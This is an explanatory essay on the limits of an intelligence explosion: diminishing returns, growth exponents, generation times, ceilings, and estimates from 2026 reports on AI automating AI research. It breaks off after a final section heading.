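# Limits to an intelligence explosion: whether returns diminish, where growth would stop, and whether the height of the ceiling matters

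## What the intelligence explosion argument says and what it leaves open

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that occurs because AI systems build better AI systems. Researchers call the loop in which each AI system helps build its successor recursive self-improvement. This loop can run without an explosion if each system helps only a little in building the next. AI may then contribute to its own development for years while progress continues at an ordinary pace.

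The argument for an intelligence explosion is old and short. Anyone who accepts it has a reason to expect machines to overtake people, but can't tell from it where machine intelligence would stop growing.

### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any person and could design a machine better than itself. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would be "left far behind". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make,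 provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good's argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper that is mostly about how brains store memory and meaning. He also thought someone would probably build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the argument doesn't depend on the date.

People who discuss the argument often run together three claims:

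- AI progress speeds up for a while.
- AI ability ends up far above the human level.
- AI ability grows without limit.

Good's reasoning supports the claim about speed, but it is incomplete. Although each round has a better designer than the last, the design problem may also get harder, and Good never weighed one against the other. He came closest in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains the usual way. Good answered that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This is a generous assumption about returns, since it means that doubling the spending would be enough to get from average human ability to more than that of any genius who ever lived.

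In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) survey the methods by which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) improve with experience. They point out that a gain in one round does not guarantee a gain in the next, and that an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at improving itself. Good's machine avoids the second problem by definition, since it surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but real systems might not avoid it.

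The claim that AI ends far above the human level also comes largely from Good's definition, because the machine that starts his process is already far more capable than any person. Current versions of the argument start with less capable AI that can do the research jobs at an AI company. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define the explosion purely by its speed, as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. If the process starts with AI at this lower level, whether it gets far above people depends on how long improvements in AI keep leading to further improvements, which has to be argued separately.

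Good gave no argument that growth would be unlimited. Machines can improve forever without ever passing a fixed level. Suppose the first improvement adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Every machine is better than the one before, but the total gain never reaches two units. People would be "left far behind" even if machines stopped at a thousand times human ability. Good declined to speculate about the later machines ("who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"). The paper's nearest thing to an estimate of the limit is a finite number, but it measures value rather than ability. An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least a hundred billion pounds to the world, and Good thought an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", though he allowed that the value could be negative.

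Hardly anyone defends unlimited growth as a literal forecast. Some of the equations that researchers use for the loop do pass every finite level before a fixed date. But Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen; the people who use such equations typically expect them to stop fitting at some point. The claim can still mislead when it goes unstated. Ord notes that some people who discuss an explosion tacitly assume it would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and think that showing growth must end somewhere refutes the whole argument, when it refutes only the claim of unlimited growth and not the other two claims.

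### Measuring a very large gain

Measuring how far intelligence would rise requires a unit, and intelligence has no agreed one. Even in chess, progress can correctly be described as either roughly linear or exponential, depending on the scale. Chess programs have improved by roughly equal steps over time on the Elo scale, which is used to rate players. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of an underlying strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by those odds.

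Researchers therefore often measure effective compute instead, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If a company keeps the same chips but gets the same result from half the computation, its effective compute doubles, just as if it had bought twice as many chips. If it does both, its effective compute quadruples. This measure is useful because researchers can estimate it, but a billion times the effective compute need not make a system a billion times as clever, and it is unclear what that would mean. When a model of the loop tracks only efficiency, Ord prefers to call the result an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, because the growth is in the amount of AI work that a given stock of chips can do.

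The gains under discussion are large enough that people count them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A thousand-fold gain is three orders of magnitude, or about ten doublings, and a billion-fold gain is nine, or about thirty doublings. A quantity that doubled every month would grow a billion-fold in about two and a half years, and one that doubled every year would take about thirty years.

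### The S-shaped curve

Few things double thirty times before something slows their growth. Suppose ten rabbits live on an island with no foxes, and their number doubles every year while food is plentiful. As the island fills, food gets scarcer and growth slows, until the population levels off at the number the island can feed. A graph of the population over time looks like a stretched S, with a slow start, a steep middle and a flat top.

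The flat top is a ceiling, a level the process cannot pass however long it runs. Early counts are a poor guide to its height. Suppose one island can feed 10,000 rabbits and another can feed ten million, and growth slows in proportion to how full each island is, as in the simplest standard model. After three years each island has about 80 rabbits, and the counts differ by less than one. After ten years the small island has about 5,000 and the large one about 10,000. After thirteen years the counts are about 9,000 and 81,000. The large island's ceiling is a thousand times higher, but the rabbits take only about ten years longer to reach it than to reach the small island's.

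An intelligence explosion could follow a similar shape. In Ord's account, some damping effect starts too small to notice and eventually dominates, perhaps because few improvements are left to find or because the system's own size and complexity hinder it. Growth could still span many orders of magnitude before then, in which case a model with no ceiling may describe most of it very well.

Good's argument leaves two questions open. The first is whether returns diminish, meaning that each further unit of research effort or ability yields a smaller improvement than the last, and if they do, whether the loop adds effort fast enough to compensate. Researchers have tried to estimate that balance from past AI progress. The second is where the ceiling lies. Answering one question does not settle the other, because returns can diminish forever even if there is no ceiling, and growth can reach a ceiling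 after a long period of high returns.

The argument also leaves open whether the ceiling's height matters to people. Someone on the island who grows vegetables has lost the whole garden by the time there are 10,000 rabbits, so growth to ten million makes no difference to them, though it would matter a good deal to someone who sells rabbit fur. People facing a billion-fold gain in AI might be in either position. They might never notice whether growth had stopped there or continued, because everything that intelligence could do for them, or to them, had already happened. Or there might be problems that only the higher ceiling makes solvable. Other limits may take effect long before AI reaches either level. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring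 an election forward from its constitutional date. If delays of that kind set the pace of ordinary life, much of the ceiling's height would have little effect on it.

### Why the questions are practical in 2026

For most of the time since 1965, these questions were about a hypothetical machine. As of late 2026, AI does a large and growing share of the work of building AI, and the companies building it publish figures on this.

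Anthropic reported that as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company also tests each new model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

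Claude agents have also run a research project from start to finish, on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

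AI is also working with less human supervision. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

OpenAI announced in September that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including jobs that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) notes that this figure measures the work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. People at OpenAI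 still set the priorities and judge the results, and they stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

None of this amounts to an explosion yet, and the estimated gains are smaller for the speed of research than for the amount of code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When it polled 130 of its research staff in March, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said AI was making its AI research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Part of the explanation is that the slowest step limits the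 overall pace. Once Claude was producing so much code, the people reviewing it became the bottleneck. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time, and says computing power may limit progress more as other obstacles are removed.

Anthropic also concedes that its rising trends may turn out to be S-curves. It thinks a stall is unlikely because every ability it can measure has kept to the same curve, and it has not yet seen that curve bend. This is decent evidence that the bend has not come, but very weak evidence of how high the ceiling is, because the early part of an S-curve can look much the same whether the ceiling is low or high.

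Decisions already depend on the answers. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that on the same weekend OpenAI published its figures, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules. How urgent these measures are depends a good deal on whether the loop is about to speed up or stall.

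There are four main views on where the argument leads. Some people expect growth to stop so far above the human level that the exact height hardly matters. Sceptics expect returns to fall too soon for an explosion to happen. A more quantitative camp expects a large but bounded explosion and tries to estimate its size. Others think the height of the ceiling matters a great deal, because what AI could do after an explosion depends on where the explosion stopped. These camps overlap. Ord, for example, worked out the mathematics of the most explosive cases but thinks self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion, according to an interview that Wiblin (2026) recorded in July.

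## Why diminishing returns and a ceiling are different things

Diminishing returns don't imply that growth must stop, although people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion often argue that they do. Some processes with diminishing returns stop almost at once, some continue forever, and some speed up. The outcome depends on how quickly returns fall and whether the extra research that AI supplies makes up for the fall.

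### Gains that shrink from round to round

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to lay out Good's argument so that people could check each step. He found that its most crucial assumption was what he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its designer, it can design a successor at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. At 10% a round, intelligence rises a hundredfold in 49 rounds.

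Chalmers thought that an opponent's most promising move was to deny this thesis, and he gave an example of how it might fail. Perhaps, beyond some point, a 10% increase in intelligence yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, which yields only 2.5% in the one after. After three rounds the machine is at 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025, or about 1.18 times the starting level. After six rounds it is at 1.21, and it never passes 1.22, however many rounds there are.

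Halving makes the gains shrink quickly. Suppose instead that each gain is only a tenth smaller than the last, so that 10% leads to 9%, then 8.1%, then 7.3%. The machines now level off at about 2.65 times their starting level, which is a much higher ceiling but still nothing like an explosion. Both series have a ceiling because the percentages add up to a finite total, 20% in the first case and 100% in the second, and compounding raises the final figure by only a limited amount.

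If the gains shrink slowly enough, there is no ceiling. Suppose the first round adds one unit of ability, the second adds half a unit, the third adds a third, and the nth adds 1/n. The first two additions are the same as in the earlier series of one, a half, a quarter and so on, whose total never reaches two, but the total of this series eventually passes every level. The third and fourth additions together come to more than half a unit, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on, with each group twice as long as the last. Growth becomes so slow, though, that anyone watching would think it had stopped. After a billion rounds the total is only about 21 units, and reaching 42 takes about a billion billion rounds.

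Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still found the proportionality thesis plausible. He expected a 10% gain in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs that would make the next gain well over 10%. His evidence was that fairly small differences among people seem to make a huge difference to what they design. Alan Turing designed a computer, for example, while an average person designs nothing of importance. This is some reason to think that returns were high around the human level when nobody had yet designed a computer, but it is very little evidence about returns once the easier inventions have been made.

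His other, stronger reply is that the thesis doesn't have to hold forever. To show that machines would end up far above people, Chalmers only needs it to hold for a limited number of rounds, and he suggested a hundred as an example. His version of the argument can therefore succeed even if there is a ceiling, as long as it is high enough.

### The growth equation

Counting rounds is convenient for arithmetic, but most researchers treat progress as continuous and describe it with one equation:

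dA/dt = kA^s

Here A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, and k sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, s, determines how strongly present ability affects the rate of further improvement. Doubling A multiplies that rate by 2^s.

To compare different values of s, suppose every process starts with one unit of ability and an improvement rate of one unit a year.

- If s is 0, ability makes no difference to speed. The AI gains one unit every year, and each doubling takes twice as long as the last.
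- If s is 1/2, an AI with four times the ability improves twice as fast. Ability grows roughly as the square of time, and each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.
- If s is 1, speed is proportional to ability. This is exponential growth, and every doubling takes the same time, a little over eight months.
- If s is 2, doubling the ability quadruples the speed, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. The first takes six months, the second three months, the third six weeks, and all of them together take one year.

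The last case is singular growth, which means that ability passes every finite level before a fixed date. The differences in timing are enormous:

| Growth exponent s | Time to double | Time to a thousand-fold gain | Time to a billion-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 999 years | About a billion years |
| 1/2 | 10 months | 61 years | 63,000 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 7 years | 21 years |
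| 2 | 6 months | 9 hours short of a year | 0.03 seconds short of a year |

When s is 0 or 1/2, each doubling takes longer than the last, but there is no ceiling. Even a negative exponent, where a more able AI improves more slowly, doesn't produce one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* includes a list of growth rates that goes as far as an AI whose speed of improvement falls exponentially as its ability rises. Its ability still grows without limit, as the logarithm of time. (The additions of 1/n above are roughly this case, worked out in rounds.)

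In the equation dA/dt = kA^s, diminishing returns alone can never stop growth. Ord regards this as a by-product of the equation's simple form, not a discovery about AI, since slightly more flexible equations easily produce ceilings. Anyone who fits this equation to data has therefore already assumed that there is no ceiling.

The threshold at s = 1 separates growth that slows from growth that becomes singular, but processes just on either side of it are very similar for a long time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out exact solutions for exponents a little above 1. With the same starting point as in the table, he puts the singularity at one year when s is 2, and his formula gives ten years when s is 1.1 and a hundred years when s is 1.01. The singularity comes later as s gets closer to 1, but it still arrives in finite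 time for any s above 1.

By the same formulas, a billion-fold gain takes about 19 years when s is 1.01, 21 years when s is 1, and 23 years when s is 0.99. The first process goes to infinity within a century, the second grows at a steady rate forever, and the third gradually slows. But if people would stop noticing improvements after the first billion-fold gain, they would have little reason to care which process they were in.

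### Harder ideas against more researchers

Economists have an equation for research that explains where the exponent comes from. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its basic productivity. λ accounts for duplicated effort and is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time less than doubles progress, because they get in each other's way or discover the same things. β, which is above zero, accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web, a good idea that AI companies could only discover once.

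If the number of researchers stays fixed, A appears in this equation only with the power 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress slows in percentage terms. Technology has nevertheless grown exponentially, and Jones's explanation was that better technology supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Suppose AI does all the research, and let A stand for its efficiency, so that a stock of chips C provides an amount of labour L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation turns L^λ into C^λ × A^λ. There are now two powers of A multiplied together, A^λ and A^(1 − β), and multiplying powers means adding the exponents. With the number of chips fixed, the result is the growth equation again, with

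s = 1 + λ − β

The exponent s is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

For example, let λ be 0.6. If β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and s is 1.1, and every doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by about 7%. If β is 0.8, then r is 0.75 and s is 0.8, and every doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13%. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the additional AI labour more than makes up for this only in the first. So a sceptic can't refute an explosion just by showing that research is getting harder, which is nearly always true.

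The ratio r is also the number of times AI software doubles when cumulative research effort (the total over time) doubles. In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) explain the threshold at 1 with a simple system. It has built up 200 units of input, which produce 20 units of output. It reinvests a tenth of the output, or 2 units, so its input grows by 1%. Once it has 400 units of input, growing by 1% takes 4 units, which requires 40 units of output. Growth therefore speeds up if output has more than doubled by then, and slows if it has less than doubled.

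They offer the human population as an example of accelerating growth. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million to 400 million, then 660 years to double again, then 140, then 60, then 40. Population growth has slowed since, which fits their view that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve. As a system approaches a physical limit, r falls below 1. So s in the growth equation is not really a constant, and measuring it today gives only its present value.

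Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the same condition: with research fully automated and the stock of chips fixed, growth becomes singular if and only if r is above 1. It calls the case above this threshold "foom" and the case below it "fizzle", terms borrowed from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe growth with s below 1 as "fizzling out". The word "fizzle" is a little misleading because it suggests that growth stops, whereas when s is 0.8, ability keeps growing forever, roughly as the fifth power of time. Such growth might be too slow to call an explosion, but it could still make AI far more capable.

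Tadepalli argues that a single ratio isn't enough. He separates AI's efficiency, which determines how much work the available chips can do, from its capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. Each has its own returns. Both returns must be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion, and the lower one determines how fast growth is. More copies of an AI don't help with a task that none of them can do. And if AI can do every task but the amount of AI labour doesn't grow, spreading it over more tasks soon stops helping. In this model too, returns below 1 slow growth but don't put a ceiling on it.

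The letter r means different things in different papers. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is s here, while Epoch AI uses it for the ratio λ/β. The two quantities pass 1 together, so the confusion is easy to miss, but they can differ elsewhere. Suppose λ is 0.25 and β is 0.5. The ratio is then 0.5 and the exponent is 0.75, so ability grows roughly as the fourth power of time. Someone who mistook the ratio for the exponent would conclude that it grows only as the square.

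### Why the loop runs in steps

All the equations so far assume that an improvement speeds up research the instant it exists. In practice, people or AIs have to design, train, test and deploy each new system before it can help build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026), Ord examined what happens to an explosion when the loop runs in steps like this. He calls the time one cycle of the loop takes the generation time.

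In continuous time, the process with s = 2 passed every finite level within a year. Now suppose each improvement takes effect only at the end of the year, so that the AI's ability rises once a year by the square of its current level. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806, about 3.3 million and then, in the sixth year, more than ten trillion. Growth is still extraordinarily fast, but ability can never become infinite, because there are only finitely many steps before any given date and each one adds a finite amount.

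Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the steps get shorter. The standard example comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years, and that AI running on those chips takes over the work of designing them. The first doubling takes two years. The AI designers now run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... adds up to four, so infinitely many doublings fit within four years.

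The two-year series, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, is a later simplification of Solomonoff's model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that steady spending added artificial researchers to the human community of computer scientists. His equations went to infinity after about 11 years at one rate of spending, and after about four and a half years at ten times that rate. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down, and that "infinity is a bit high", but he thought growth of at least a hundredfold in those 11 years was very likely.

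In this series, the thirtieth doubling, which completes a billion-fold gain, would have to take about a tenth of a second. In that time the AI would have to design a new generation of chips, make them and move onto them.

Ord proved a general result about growth in steps, which he calls the singularity theorem. Growth is singular if and only if two things are true:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
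- The gains add up to an infinite total.

Both conditions are necessary. If the generation times add up to infinity, there are only finitely many rounds before any given date. If the gains add up to a finite total, there is a ceiling. But the gains don't have to grow. Adding one unit every round is enough, and so is adding 1/n in round n, provided the generation times add up to a finite total. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink too slowly, because their total is infinite.

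Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord gives two examples to show how sharp the line is between singular and non-singular growth. In the first, the generation time shrinks as 1/n and the AI's ability A becomes 2^A times larger each round, yet the growth is not singular. In the second, the generation time shrinks very slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the growth is singular even though each round adds only 1/n to A.

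Suppose we measure time in years and the first process starts at one unit of ability. After four rounds, a little more than two years in, its ability is a number with 620 digits. The second process goes to infinity after about 100 years, but a year before the end it has gained only about 460 units. The singular process therefore lags behind the other for almost its whole history. The theorem classifies processes by how they end, which can be a very poor guide to how far they get in any period that people care about.

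Ord concludes that singular growth is much harder to achieve than the continuous equations imply. When the loop runs in steps that can't get arbitrarily short, growth that is faster than exponential but not singular becomes the normal case, whereas in continuous time it occurs only in a narrow range. Both Ord and Moravec give the example in which ability, A, improves at a rate of roughly A × log(A), which is slightly more than proportional to ability. Ability then grows as an exponential of an exponential but remains finite at every date.

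### A floor on the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some feedback loops in AI development are very slow. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades, and improving the main stage of a model's training takes months. Other loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools that surround it, take only seconds, but they improve only a small part of the system. An AI that keeps redesigning its own tools will probably find some improvements and then run out, unless something also improves the model itself.

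Suppose the generation time falls for a while and then reaches a floor. If each round multiplies ability by the same factor, growth from then on is ordinary exponential, though perhaps very fast. If each round adds only a fixed amount, growth becomes linear.

In Solomonoff's series, the billion-fold gain comes just before the end of the fourth year if doubling times can shrink without limit. If no doubling can take less than a month, it comes after about six years. With a minimum of six months it takes 17 years, and with a minimum of a year it takes 31. Any minimum, however short, prevents growth from reaching infinity in a finite time. But a one-month minimum delays the billion-fold gain by only about two years, so ruling out infinite growth gives little reason to think an explosion unlikely.

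Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar result with a different model. He uses the ratio of the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research to the rate at which research gets harder. When both are constant, this ratio is the same as r. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger improvements later, but each improvement has to pass through a full development cycle before it can help with the next. The effect of a small improvement can therefore at most multiply by this ratio each cycle. With a ratio of 2 and a cycle of six months, the effect can at most double every six months. Spending more on research can bring growth closer to this limit, but only a shorter cycle or a higher ratio can raise the limit.

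### Where the ceiling comes in

None of this has produced a ceiling yet. A floor on the generation time limits how fast ability grows, but not how far. To get one, the equation needs a damping term. The standard version, which also describes the rabbits on their island, subtracts this term from exponential growth:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the height of the ceiling. The damping term is a fraction A/K of the growth term, so when the ceiling is a billion times the starting level, it removes a billionth of the growth at first and a thousandth after a million-fold gain. It removes a tenth or more only in the last three or four of the thirty doublings to the ceiling. Ord shows that the same subtraction works for faster kinds of growth. The damping could come from any of several limits, such as hardware, algorithms or training data, and the equation doesn't determine which would come first.

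With a floor and a ceiling in place, Ord describes an explosion in phases:

1. Human researchers drive progress, and AI ability grows exponentially at roughly the pace they can sustain.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls towards machine speed. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time stops falling. AI does all the research, and growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
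4. The damping term takes over, growth slows, and ability levels off at the ceiling.

The explosion thus first stops accelerating and later stops growing. Ord finds this course plausible but doesn't present it as a forecast. The third phase depends on every round improving AI by the same factor, which is close to assuming the proportionality thesis again. If the gains per round shrink once the generation time reaches its floor, growth in the third phase will be slower than exponential, and the second phase may be the only dramatic one.

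Burtsev models the ceiling differently. He assumes that research becomes harder without limit as AI approaches a fixed frontier, so his ratio always falls below 1 in the end. He ran the model with the same frontier and different strengths of feedback. Without feedback, AI took 72 years to go from 50% to 80% of the way to the frontier. With weak feedback, which never pushed the ratio above 1, it took 53 years, and with the strongest feedback he tried, it took less than six months. He chose the numbers for illustration, so the exact times mean little, but in the model stronger feedback brought AI towards the ceiling far sooner without moving the ceiling. He also thinks the frontier is specific to one way of building AI, so a new scientific idea might move it, and growth could then take off again.

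### Four cases, and why early measurements can't tell them apart

Returns and ceilings can therefore combine in four ways. In the table, returns are rising if the percentage growth rate increases as AI becomes more capable (s above 1), and falling if the rate decreases (s below 1).

| | No ceiling | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| **Rising returns** | Growth keeps speeding up. It is singular only if the generation time also shrinks to zero fast enough. Example: s = 2. | Growth speeds up, then levels off, perhaps many orders of magnitude above the start. Example: Ord's phases. |
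| **Falling returns** | Growth keeps slowing but eventually passes every level. Examples: s = 1/2, or additions of 1/n. | Growth slows and then stops. Example: gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5%, which stop about 21% above the start. |

Growth with a ceiling can stay ahead of growth without one for a long time. With the starting conditions used earlier, a process with s = 1/2 has no ceiling but takes about 2,000 years to achieve a million-fold gain. An explosion that reached a million-fold gain after a few years and then stopped would stay ahead of it until then. On any timescale that matters to people now alive, the returns could make far more difference than whether a ceiling exists.

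It is very hard to tell from past growth which case applies. Suppose one AI improves by 10%, then 9%, then 8.1%, with each percentage gain a tenth smaller than the last. Another AI adds a tenth of its starting ability every round, so it improves by 10%, then 9.1%, then 8.3%. After five rounds, the first is at 1.48 times its starting level and the second is at 1.50. With the usual errors in measuring AI progress, nobody could tell them apart. But the first will never get past 2.65 times its starting level, while the second has no ceiling and reaches a hundred times its starting level after 990 rounds.

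Speeding up is not decisive evidence either. Ord imagines that some measure of AI ability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the equation dA/dt = kA^s, all growth faster than exponential is singular, so someone who knew only that equation would conclude that this growth was singular. But if the pattern continued, ability would never become infinite, though it would still pass a billion times its starting level in about two years.

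Whether growth is singular depends on the whole curve, including the part that hasn't happened yet, and faster growth later can make up for a slow stretch. Cunningham and colleagues make the related point that acceleration can sustain itself for a time and then stop as bottlenecks appear. Burtsev adds that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop is amplifying itself, since heavy spending can produce fast growth without it, and a loop that has just begun to amplify itself may look ordinary.

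Ord counts a finding that s is above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and a finding that it is below 1 as evidence against one. He would also want to know how s has been changing, and how quickly and how far the generation time can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their generation times. But he holds that measurements over a finite stretch can't show how the process ends without strong assumptions about the form of the equation.

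## The view that growth stops only far above us, so the exact height hardly matters

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has forecast that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI, an event he calls the Singularity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the name comes from the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. A billion-fold gain is finite, so the name doesn't strictly fit the forecast. Some people who expect an intelligence explosion would find this mismatch harmless. They accept that growth must stop somewhere, but think it will stop so far above the human level that humans couldn't tell a billion-fold gain from an unlimited one.

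The argument for this view has four steps:

1. Growth has a ceiling, because physics limits how much any machine can compute.
2. The ceiling is probably far above the human level, since what holds human brains back is biology, and machines don't share it.
3. Whether machines can out-plan, out-invent and outnumber people depends on abilities well below the ceiling, and so does nearly everything else that matters to people.
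4. People would therefore see little difference between an AI a billion times as capable as they are and one of unlimited ability.

There is good reason to believe that the ceiling is well above the human level, but it is much less clear that AI would settle everything people care about before reaching it.

### Why the human level is an unlikely place for a ceiling

Chalmers sorts machine intelligence into three grades. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He concludes that there will be AI++ unless something like a war, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it. He says known physics rules out unlimited growth, though he thinks an intelligence explosion might push speed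 and intelligence to the physical limits. He suggests a hundred times human intelligence as a figure for AI++, so his conclusion would still hold if growth stopped at a thousand times.

Chalmers doubts that people are already at or near the top. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last three million years or so, and he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach an upper bound. The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence* (2014), suggesting that people are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because we were the first to do it.

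The known limits on human brains also have little to do with intelligence itself. A brain has to fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal. It runs on about 20 watts, while a large data centre can draw a hundred megawatts, as much as five million brains. Berglas (2008), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, adds that nobody can extend or copy a brain, that it takes many years to develop, and that its intelligence dies with it, which are all limits that software doesn't have.

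Neurons are also slow. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare them with transistors. Transistors can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million to one. They suppose that it takes a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike. A digital mind could then think 10,000 times faster than a person on hardware that already existed in 2025. It would get through a year of thought in 53 minutes and a century in less than four days.

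Yudkowsky and Soares intend the figure of a thousand steps to be generous. It would be enough for a signal whose strength changed at 999 points along its path, with each change depending on the one before. But it covers only the signal. Scientists disagree about how much computation it takes to determine whether a neuron fires, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if this needed well over a thousand further steps in series. The estimate is about what transistors permit, and nobody has built a mind that runs this way. A system as large as a brain would probably have to spread across many chips, and signals take time to travel between them.

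Speed is also different from intelligence. Running a dog's brain 10,000 times faster would not produce an engineer. Chalmers distinguishes the two for this reason, but notes that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion. So even if people were near the ceiling for the quality of thought, machines could still do far more thinking.

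The computer scientist Marcus Hutter is less confident that people are far from the top. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter 2012) uses a formal measure that scores any agent between 0 and 1 by how well it would do on average across all possible environments, with simpler environments counting for more. No computer can run the most intelligent possible agent on this measure, called AIXI, but computers could get closer and closer to it. Nobody knows where people fall on the scale. Hutter doubts that we are close to the best achievable score, but says he can't rule it out.

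Hutter gives noughts and crosses as a simple case where the ceiling is within easy reach. Anyone can learn to play it perfectly, and after that more intelligence doesn't help. In chess, people are still a long way below the ceiling. Hutter thinks life in general is more like chess, because people are more intelligent than dogs, dogs are more intelligent than worms, and there is no good argument that the series ends with us. This is sensible but not very strong, since the existence of less intelligent animals doesn't show that anything could be more intelligent than us. The limits of skulls and neurons are better evidence, because they give specific reasons why a human brain falls short of what is possible.

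### Hawkins, Muehlhauser and a remark credited to Berglas

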